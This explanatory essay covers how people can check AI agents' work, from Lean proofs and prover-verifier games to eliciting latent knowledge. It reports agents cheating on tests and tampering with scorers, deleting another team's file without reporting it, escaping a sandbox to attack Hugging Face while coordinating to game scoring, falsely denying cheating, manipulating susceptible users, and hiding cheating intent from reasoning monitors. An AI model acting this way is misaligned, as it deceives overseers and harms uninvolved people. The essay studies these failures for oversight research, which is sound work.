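Code can also pass every reasonable test and still be unacceptable to a maintainer, who helps decide which changes go into a project. It may duplicate something the project already has, alter parts that nobody asked about, or be so tangled that the next change takes a week. The tests in SWE-Bench Pro check only whether the new feature works and the existing ones still do. OpenAI reports that leading models' pass rate on these tests rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but a manager who sees only passing tests should not assume that the code is fit to keep. Tangled code does affect later results, but only months afterward, when another change takes longer than it should.

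### Getting the result by cheating

An agent that knows how the principal will judge it can produce the result without doing the work. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

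Cheating included tampering with the program that scored the work, reaching the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. One agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The person who gave it the task would have seen the result they wanted, even though the other team had lost a file it needed.

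The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of those near the top is less certain. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also cheated in 4.1% of runs, the margin of error is 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also depend on the 25 scenarios Gray Swan chose, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a model will cheat at a particular company.

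A passed test is less reliable evidence that a model did the task if models often pass by cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. The string is supposed to prove that the model got in, but some models found it in a solution published online or in the test's own files. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time. Someone who saw only the passes and assumed they were genuine would have been wrong about more than a third of them.

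Giving the models a list of forbidden methods and warning them that cheating meant automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more when given these instructions, and some of the remaining cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test's own systems. Other audits have found far less cheating. Kouremetis notes that NIST, the US standards agency, found it in 0.3% of its records from one set of such tasks. NIST examined older runs and warns that its search may have missed cases.

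Keeping some tests secret exposes a program that merely returns the right answers to the known tests, like the drug-dose program that worked for only 20 weights. But *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that secret tests added very little to the detection of cheating on programming problems, while a language model that judged the solutions was highly effective in clear cases. A likely reason secret tests added so little is that honest programs also fail them, so a failure shows that the program is wrong but not that the agent cheated. Secret tests are still useful to a manager who only wants to know whether the program works.

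A manager can also include a test that contradicts the instructions. If the instructions say to charge a customer once for moving, the test could pass only when the program charges twice. An honest agent will fail that test or point out the contradiction. An agent that passes it has followed the test instead of the instructions, and probably does the same elsewhere.

People who use AI agents at work seldom report this kind of cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified complaints about agents from public posts. A program sorted 622 of them under destructive actions, but only 45 under tampering with tests and 87 under faking a measurement. These low numbers are poor evidence that cheating seldom happens, because a user notices a deleted database at once but may never notice a weakened test. Still, cheating may be rarer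 in ordinary work than in Gray Swan's scenarios.

Training on results can make the problem worse, because it rewards a model for passing regardless of how it passed. Faisal mentions Anthropic research published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later behaved badly in more serious ways. The damage can also reach people uninvolved in the task. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to cheat the automatic scoring. The principal could not have learned about the attack or the messages from a perfect score.

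### What the agent says it achieved

When results are slow or hard to see, a principal often has only the agent's own report of them. The manager can read "all tests pass and no customer is charged twice", but cannot tell from the sentence whether it is true. Such a report is weaker evidence than the result itself, because an agent that misunderstood the task will sincerely report success, a careless one may report checks it skipped, and a deceptive one will write whatever will convince the manager.

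Judging by results is difficult in research, because the report is often the main thing anyone reads. Suppose an agent spends a month looking for a better way to train a model, and reports that its method improves training as much as the best one known. A manager with only the write-up cannot tell whether the real gain is that large or a tenth of that. Someone has to run the method and measure the gain without relying on the agent.

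The principal also can't assume that the agent followed the procedure it was given. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on a study from July 2026, reports that research agents ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring, how often to get their work reviewed and how long the paper could be. A principal can check a paper's length by counting its pages, but checking how the agent spent its time requires records that the agent did not write.

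Asking the agent is not a reliable substitute for such records. In July 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published tests of five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. It counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or broke the rules. All five cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*. UK AISI regards these rates as minimums because it used another model to search the records, and that model may have missed some cases. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when the researchers asked them. The institute does not take this as proof that they intended to deceive. A false denial misleads anyone who relies on it, whether the model is lying or has no accurate account of what it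 did.

An admission of failure is more credible than a claim of success, because an agent has less to gain from making up a failure. If an agent reports that it could not get the February invoices to add up, the manager should believe it and ask for help. If it reports that all the tests pass, the manager can rerun them on a separate system that the agent cannot alter.

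## Can the agent put its work in a form that a weaker checker can verify?

Rerunning the tests protects the manager from a false report, but only a mathematical proof can cover the cases that nobody thought to test. A proof may be very hard to find even when it is easy to check, just as a sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check. The agent could therefore find the proof and hand it over with its program, and a simple proof checker could confirm it. This won't work for a discharge sheet or advice, because nobody can state mathematically what makes them right. For such work, researchers have tried training models to write so that a weaker reader can follow and check the work.

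### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, the language of Meta's disputed textbook translations, a proof is a long expression built from a short list of permitted steps. A proof that A implies B, for example, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program called the kernel checks that every function receives the kind of input it accepts. This check doesn't depend on what A and B are about or how anyone thought of the proof.

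Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if an AI system invents nonsensical steps, because the proof checker will reject the proof and the system will have to try again. The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, so it rejects an invalid one whether the error was careless or dishonest. Training a model against the kernel should therefore make it better at writing valid proofs, whereas training it against a human reader can make it better at fooling the reader.

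In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that it had checked the classification of finite simple groups in this way. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a Lean version of 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about six working years.

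The work exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing assumptions, but 34 needed more attention. The most substantial was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to prove by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. A separate project led by Tsinghua University found similar errors in part of the same literature. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, a Chinese news report on that project, explains that human readers often pass over such errors or correct them without noticing. Back-translators, unlike the kernel, also tend to pass over a wrong word or correct it without noticing.

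A computer can check a proof that nobody understands. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. He had written the proof with Claude, and it runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, was more confident in it than in any other proof he had encountered, although neither he nor anyone else understood it. Mathematicians still have to work out why the hypothesis is true.

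### Checking the checker

If the kernel has a bug, it may accept a false proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that Lean's developers therefore recommend running important proofs through several checkers written by different people, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Few serious bugs were found for many years, but the number found in Lean's kernel and in other checkers spiked briefly in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs. Kleppmann had described sneaking an invalid proof past the checker as virtually impossible, which now looks slightly too confident.

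Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to. But training that rewards accepted proofs would reward a proof that exploits a bug as much as a valid proof. The best remedy is a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness, and Breitner wrote one shortly before the Riemann proof appeared.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that Lean's kernel and an independent checker called lean4lean accepted all 175,187 files. Breitner's checker and another called nanoda accepted the complete proof, which took nanoda less than half an hour. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so one Anthropic product was helping to check the work of another, but the results don't rest on Claude's judgement because Claude was only running other people's programs. Dozens of people also compiled the files themselves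 and obtained the same proof, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Someone also has to check the axioms, which are the statements that Lean accepts without proof. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) stated the classification of finite simple groups long before anyone could prove it in Lean. To leave out the proofs, van Doorn openly added an axiom that grants any statement. With that axiom, the kernel would accept a one-line proof of the classification, or of 1 = 2. Such an axiom is easy to catch because Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem. Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms behind the Riemann proof.

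### A proof of what?

A valid proof is useful only if it proves the right thing. Suppose a manager wants a program that sorts invoices by date, and the specification (the precise statement of what the program must do) requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order, and the kernel will accept a proof of that. If *x* is the input and *y* the output, the specification needs two conditions:

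*y*₁ ≤ *y*₂ ≤ … ≤ *y*ₙ, and *y* contains the same items as *x*, each the same number of times.

A billing program that never charges anybody meets the rule that no customer may pay twice in one month. An honest agent would probably point out that the rule doesn't require the program to charge anyone. But training that rewards only accepted proofs favours the programs that are easiest to prove correct, and a program that does nothing is among the easiest.

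A reader can also assume that a proof covers more than it does. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts on unsolved problems in mathematics and withdrew three of them within a day because of errors. Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, points out that in about 38 cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with a valid Lean proof could easily have assumed it did, and would have been wrong for about one theorem in eight.

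The Riemann proof is much stronger in this respect. Experts had already carefully reviewed the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. It takes only a few lines: wherever the zeta function is zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is ½. It also excludes the input 1, where mathematicians leave the function undefined but Lean has to give it some value. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Anyone who hires an agent to write a proof would do well to have other people settle the statement before the agent starts work, as happened here.

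The classification of finite simple groups has a much longer statement, because a reader also needs the definitions of 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. A mistake in these definitions that makes the statement too strong tends to come out when the proof fails, whereas one that makes it too weak only makes the proof easier. For example, if the Lean version described the largest exceptional group wrongly, so that the real one was missing from the list, the theorem would be false and a sound kernel would accept no proof of it. But if it defined one family so loosely that every finite simple group belonged to it, the theorem would be trivial to prove. Reviewers should therefore look hardest for definitions that are too broad and assumptions that exclude too many cases.

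### What Anthropic proved about 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem applied formal proof to ordinary software, with Claude writing proofs for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Such proofs used to take years of expert effort, which made them impractical for most projects, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

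The project derived its formal specifications from fuzz tests the libraries already had, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A fuzz test runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. Claude then proved that no input up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail, whereas a fuzz test could have tried only some of those inputs. The proofs total about 180 million lines in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction.

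EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the proofs. They cover 239 entry points, about two per library, but not the parts of a library that the tests don't reach. They apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few laptops or phones use, running in a mathematical model of Linux. The test programs also do only one thing at a time, so the proofs don't cover faults that appear when several parts of a program run at once. Because many bugs would affect every version of a library, the proofs are still good evidence about the copy on an ordinary laptop, but not a guarantee.

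Within those limits, the programs will exit without crashing, misusing memory or failing a check that their programmers built in. This is valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors. While writing the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a section of memory.

But a program can exit normally with the wrong answer. An image library that turned every photograph black could satisfy a no-crash specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such errors, in which software breaks unwritten rules for how it should behave. These errors rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. The double charge for customers who move house in February is one example, and a proof can rule it out only if somebody writes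 down the rule it breaks.

Some software already has a written specification. The compression format zlib has a public standard, and Claude proved that the version in Linux follows it. This is a much stronger result than proving that the software doesn't crash, because it covers whether the output is right. The manager's billing rules are more likely to be scattered across contracts, emails and what the accounts staff remember.

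### Who reads the specification?

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude describe one of the company's programs in Lean, and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs were real but argue that a process run entirely by a model does not yet show whether code is correct. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the answer, but the argument is sound. A proof about a Lean description of a program applies to the program only if the description is accurate. If Claude misunderstood the code and described what it should do instead of what it does, the proof could succeed while the bug remained. Anthropic's library proofs avoid this problem because they are about the compiled programs.

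As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and what to assume. Checking those choices still takes much less reading than checking the code. The specification of a billing system might fill three pages where the code fills thousands, so a trusted reader could check it in an afternoon. The manager could do part of this check without reading Lean, by collecting 20 old invoices they know are right and 20 with known mistakes, then having a programmer confirm that the specification accepts the correct ones and rejects the rest.

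They could also ask a different agent for the most useless program that still meets the specification. If that agent returns a program that charges nobody, the manager will see at once that the specification has a gap. These checks require the manager's knowledge of billing but no knowledge of code. They can still miss a rule that nobody thought of, and an English version of the specification would have the same weaknesses as any back-translation.

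### When readers' approval is the reward

A proof checker can't verify an explanation or a piece of advice, so a reader has to judge it. AI companies commonly train models on readers' approval, which can improve such work but can also make its errors harder to find.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards meant to reflect human approval. They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge the models' answers to questions about long passages and solutions to programming problems. After training, people approved of more answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

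On the passages, the trained models became better at selecting or inventing evidence for a wrong answer. Their faulty programs became harder to read and more often passed the reviewers' simple tests. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere because the experiment used small models and reviewers with little time, although most people who review AI work are also short of time.

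Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong and a reader accepts 80% of the right ones. If training leads the reader to accept 64% of the wrong answers instead of 40%, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 33% to 44%, but the reader would see only that they were accepting more answers.

In a later 2024 study, Williams and colleagues found a related problem when they trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when no more than 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A company that looked only at a sample of ordinary conversations could easily have missed the manipulation. Kenton and colleagues found in their debate experiment that AI judges are vulnerable too.

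### A game between a prover and a verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to train a model whose answers would be convincing only when they were right. They first trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model became accurate, but it solved each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually lost most of their legibility (how easily a weaker reader can follow and check them).

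The game adds a much smaller model, the verifier, which reads a solution and estimates whether it is correct. The larger model, the prover, plays two roles. As the helpful prover, it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier will accept. As the sneaky prover, it tries to write wrong ones that the verifier will accept. In each round, the researchers train a verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, using the known answers, and then train the prover against it. If *v* is how far a solution's score from the verifier lies above the average for that problem, the prover's rewards are:

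| Verifier's score | Helpful and correct, or sneaky and wrong | Helpful and wrong, or sneaky and correct |
|---|---|---|
| Above average by *v* | +*v* | −*v* |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 |

In a perfect outcome, the helpful prover would always be right and the verifier would always accept its solutions (completeness), and the verifier would reject every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a stable outcome of the game has both properties. Real models only approximate this result, but over the rounds the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier.

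Its errors also became subtler. One late solution concerned two people sharing the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with each gallon covering 400. It gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. Every other step followed from that one, so the result was four gallons instead of three and a cost of $100 per person instead of $75.

The researchers then tested whether solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgements. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often. This is encouraging because the training did not use human approval.

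The evidence that the sneaky prover's solutions also became harder for people to judge is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people judged the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice could have affected the trend.

When Kirchner and colleagues instead rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, the prover's accuracy could fall below 20%. Retraining the verifier on the resulting errors made it harder to fool, but they found no clear sign that the solutions became easier for people to judge. The advantage of the game over training on approval therefore seems to depend on knowing which answers are right, and a principal who cannot read the work usually doesn't know that. A model trained on problems with known answers might also write clearly about problems without them, but Kirchner and colleagues did not test this.

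The size of the verifier also mattered. Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote gibberish. At an equal share, the verifier did not become harder to fool. The researchers could not rule out poor settings as the cause, but if there is a real lower limit on the verifier's relative size, a person may be too weak a verifier for a far more capable model.

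#### The cost in accuracy

The game made the model less accurate than training for correct answers alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% with the game and 80% with training for correctness alone. One reason may be that the helpful prover gets a lower reward for a correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing than for a wrong one that it finds slightly convincing, so the prover gains nothing from methods that the verifier cannot follow. But when the researchers put correctness first, the helpful and sneaky provers seemed to develop distinct styles, which the verifier could learn to recognise without finding any errors.

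Whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on how well the reader can tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who cannot judge the 80% model's answers has to accept them all, including the one in five that are wrong. Suppose the same person can follow the 60% model's answers, and accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Then only 13% of the answers they accept will be wrong, but they will have to find another solution for more than a third of the problems. If they accepted more than about a third of the wrong answers, they would do better to accept everything from the 80% model.

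### Giving the writing to a separate model

Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to find the answer and another to explain it. Kim and Lee did this with small open models. They trained a solver only to get correct answers to school mathematics problems, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's working more clearly. The translator played the game against a verifier in two roles. In the faithful role it had to keep the solver's answer, and in the sneaky role it had to argue for a wrong one.

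On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, so the rewriting barely reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee's version of the older game reached only 22.3%. The gap probably exaggerates the advantage of a separate translator, because their version used different models and settings from the original. They also point out that the prover in their version couldn't reason before writing its solution, which may have lowered its accuracy independently of the game.

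Kim and Lee did not test whether people could judge the translator's solutions more easily. The solutions generally became shorter and better organised, but wrong solutions can be short and well organised too. The solver was wrong 43% of the time, and for those problems the translator was instructed to write a clear solution with the wrong answer. Kim and Lee do not report how often the verifier accepted these solutions.

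#### Whose reasoning is it?

The translator gave the same final answer as the solver 99.8% of the time, a match rate Kim and Lee call faithfulness. But the translator's instructions included the solver's answer and told it to end with that answer, so the match rate mostly measures how reliably it copied the answer. The match rate reveals little about whether the rewritten reasoning is the solver's own.

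In one of their examples, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem is to find the total. The solver multiplied 42 by 3 to get 126, then added 42 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator gave the multiplication, left out the addition and still ended with 168. The sneaky translator gave the same steps but ended with 126. A reader could tell which was right only by noticing the missing step and doing the addition themselves. This is a single example, but it shows that training can shorten a solution by removing the step a reader needs to check it.

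If the principal only wants to know whether the answer is right, any complete and valid argument will do, even if the solver reasoned differently. A Lean proof, for example, is enough however Claude found it. But a manager may want to know why an agent changed the billing code, and a translator could give a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the change. Researchers could test for this by altering a step in the solver's working without changing its answer. A translator that reported the solver's reasoning would include the altered step, while one that made up its own argument might not.

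### Can anyone follow a model's own reasoning?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so a principal could read that reasoning instead of a translation. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model for cheating on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cheating when it had access to the reasoning, and 60% when it had only the model's actions. Written reasoning can therefore help a weaker checker a lot, at least when the model's plans are explicit in it.

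Other studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about how readable the reasoning is. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer, and several leading models scored well on both. Jose studied 14 reasoning models and found that most, though not Claude, often wrote illegible reasoning followed by a readable answer. The illegible parts seemed to matter, because accuracy fell by 53% when a model could use only the legible ones. Jose also found that reasoning became less legible on harder questions, which may explain some of the disagreement. Readers may therefore lose track of the reasoning on the questions where they most need to follow it.

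Readable reasoning can still leave out what mattered. Also in 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. All these models are now old, and newer ones may leave out more, since Lindsey observed that Claude Mythos 5.2 has less need to write its reasoning down.

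Developers could try to train models to write more honest reasoning, but this can teach them to hide an intention to cheat. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning that revealed such an intention, it cheated less at first. With more training, it went back to cheating often but stopped mentioning it, so a monitor reading its reasoning could no longer catch it. Developers can train a separate translator to write clearly without putting any training pressure on the solver's own reasoning, which stays available for a monitor to read, though Kim and Lee did not set out to test this advantage.

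## What can be done when no trusted reader exists?

A bilingual colleague could settle most doubts about a Chinese discharge sheet by reading it. In 2020 Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed AI debate, described a thought experiment in which nobody could do this. Klingon is a real alien language, and a language model learns from a large collection of English text and a separate large collection of Klingon text. No text appears in both languages, and no human knows both. The model becomes fluent in each, so it must have learned a lot about what Klingon words mean, but it isn't clear how to train it to tell us what they mean.

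Programs can already learn to translate between two languages without any matching texts, but their output doesn't explain which parts of a translation are uncertain. Christiano wanted a model that would also provide this information. For example, it might describe a Klingon word as the name of a small animal, probably something like a frog.

Human ratings cannot train a model to explain such text honestly, because a rater who can't read Klingon can only pick whichever English explanation of a Klingon sentence sounds better. Debate would not settle whether a word means "great success" or "minor success", because the evidence is as scattered as it was for the Chinese phrase that could be an order or a suggestion.

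Christiano suggested training a helper model to explain Klingon in English while the main model learns Klingon. A person reads part of a Klingon passage with the helper's explanations and guesses the next word. A computer can score the guess against the passage's actual next word, and training rewards the helper when people guess well. People would then use the helper to judge proposed translations, and those judgements would train a translator.

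However, a helper can improve people's guesses without explaining anything. One commenter imagined a list of fruit in which the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could tell the reader the word, or claim that the passage is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Christiano similarly worried that, unless something limits the helper to sensible explanations, it could be another copy of the model that predicts Klingon, with a person passing on its guesses. He had no convincing way to set that limit in general, but thought a crude one might work for translation, such as requiring the helper to mostly explain what terms mean.

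Even a helper that gives only definitions could pass with false ones. Suppose it swaps "left" and "right", and a Klingon story describes a warrior who raises the left hand and then lowers the right. The helper's dictionary translates the Klingon for "left" as "right", so the reader expects "left" next. The reader looks up "left" and finds the Klingon for "right", which is the correct next word. The swap would go undetected through any number of such stories, unless one mentioned something that readers knew to be on a particular side. A mention of a Klingon's heart would not help, because nobody knows which side it is on.

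### What the model knows and what people would believe

The same problem arises whenever a model learns something from data that no person has learned. A model might use patterns that nobody could explain to predict which business plans will make money, and its owner would have to decide whether to believe the prediction. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the general problem. Latent knowledge is what a model has worked out but people cannot observe, and eliciting it means getting the model to report it honestly.

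The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and chooses actions that lead to video that people like. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might end with a thief holding a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the system must somehow represent that the picture is there. The researchers would therefore like to add a reporter, an extra part that uses the system's internal workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

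Two very different reporters would do equally well in the obvious kind of training, which uses cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. The direct translator translates the system's own account of events into English, while the human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and outputs that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
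|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture in front of the camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

If training uses 1,000 cases like those in the first two rows, both reporters get all 1,000 right and receive the same score. Adding cases like the last row would help only if people labelled them correctly, but people who see a diamond will say it is there. If 20 of the 1,000 cases are like the last row and have the wrong label, the human simulator still matches all 1,000 labels while the direct translator matches only 980, so training favours the wrong reporter.

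Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the answer the agent considers most probable. If *o* is what the agent observes, the answer *y* is honest when, for every other possible answer *y*′,

Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*),

where the probabilities are the agent's own. A capable enough agent with enough information is truthful whenever it is honest, so rewarding true answers looks like a reasonable way to teach honesty. But if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, any agent that does as well as possible in training will copy the evaluator, mistakes included. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the agent may still turn out to be a copy.

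Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty and is right every time. A model trained on these labels may have learned either to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's verdict. The two methods would give the same answers until the code contained a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the engineer could not then tell which method the model was using.

The title overstates the theorem. Friedl and colleagues prove that such training cannot guarantee honesty, assuming that it does not favour one agent over another that performs equally well. Real training finds some solutions more easily than others, and honest ones might be among the easier. The theorem also covers only training that depends on the agent's behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that read the model's internal activations.

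### 197 attempts at an honest reporter

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the original report, offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. The judging was deliberately harsh, since one imaginable failure was enough to defeat a proposal. The counterexamples therefore show that a method is not guaranteed to work, and some depend on assumptions that may never hold in a real system.

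Many proposals tried to exploit the fact that the human simulator ignores whatever the camera cannot see. One was to reward a reporter whose answers change when hidden events change, but a dishonest reporter could pass by picking at random among the stories that fit the video. Another was to reward answers that help a second AI system work out what the first one is representing. Random stories would not help with that, but the reporter could encode the useful information in made-up details about something no other answer depends on, such as the far side of the moon.

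Another proposal is to penalise reporters during training if their answers jump when the system's internal state has barely changed. Suppose a thief steals a diamond and hides the theft by putting a picture of it in front of the camera. This takes one second on the first attempt and half as long on each later one, until the tenth happens between two frames of the video. A direct translator, which reports what the system knows, would describe the ninth and tenth attempts in almost the same way. A human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe, would say the diamond was missing for the first nine attempts and safe on the tenth. But a system might store its account of events in something like sentences, where inserting "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then jump as well, so training would penalise honest reporters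 too.

One proposal, which closely resembles the Klingon helper, rewards the reporter for answers that help a person predict the rest of the video. A person told that the diamond is safe will correctly predict a video of a diamond, but a person told that a picture is blocking the camera must guess what the picture shows. The false answer, that the diamond is safe, is therefore more useful for prediction.

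Training several reporters and trusting them when they agree has a similar weakness. If simulating people is easier to learn than translating, most of the reporters will simulate people, and they will agree with one another.

Other entrants suggested training on judgements by increasingly careful people, in the hope that the model would learn to judge as a perfect judge would. It might instead learn to imitate a judge slightly better than any in training, whom a clever enough thief could still fool. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) develops a version of this idea. During training, each case carries a label for how reliable its oversight is, which gives the model a reason to distinguish the levels. In use, the model is instructed to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center had considered such labels and objected that no training case would carry the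 label "ideal", so nobody could say how the model would interpret it.

### Testing honesty where readers exist

Experiments could help show whether training tends to find the direct translator or the human simulator. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano proposed using a language that many people can read, but keeping those people out of part of the training. A model that has learned English and French would be trained to answer questions about French grammar and word definitions. Bilingual people would then judge its answers about tone, such as whether a writer sounds angry or sad. The model uses tone to predict French text, so a wrong answer would probably mean that it had failed to report something it knew.

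Christiano suspected that training on grammar and definitions alone would not be enough. He was more hopeful about also rewarding answers about tone that sounded plausible and fitted the literal meaning, and put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. Another researcher put the chance of a negative result above 80% and warned that rewarding plausibility would make the remaining errors harder to spot. In the 2024 experiments, training models on human approval led people to accept more wrong answers, which supports that warning, although those reviewers had only a few minutes and did not ask sets of linked questions.

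Success with French would also be weaker evidence than it looks, because models' training text contains many honest explanations of French in English and hardly any convincing false ones. Christiano therefore suggested a further test, in which a model that had learned to play a game such as StarCraft without reading about it would have to explain the game to people.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model will report something it has learned to hide. The researchers trained a second, honest persona that they could switch on to review the model's conduct. They tried it on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in a scoring system and conceal this, much like the Claude Haiku 3.5 in the auditing experiment. The persona detected the behaviour with 96% accuracy. When the researchers switched it on in an empty conversation and asked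 it about itself, which its training had never covered, it often admitted the habit and listed the flaws it exploited. These results are impressive, but some of the accuracy came from shortcuts, because another model had written the training examples. The researchers also knew what the model was hiding, so they could tell a true confession from a false one.

### Weak teachers and strong students

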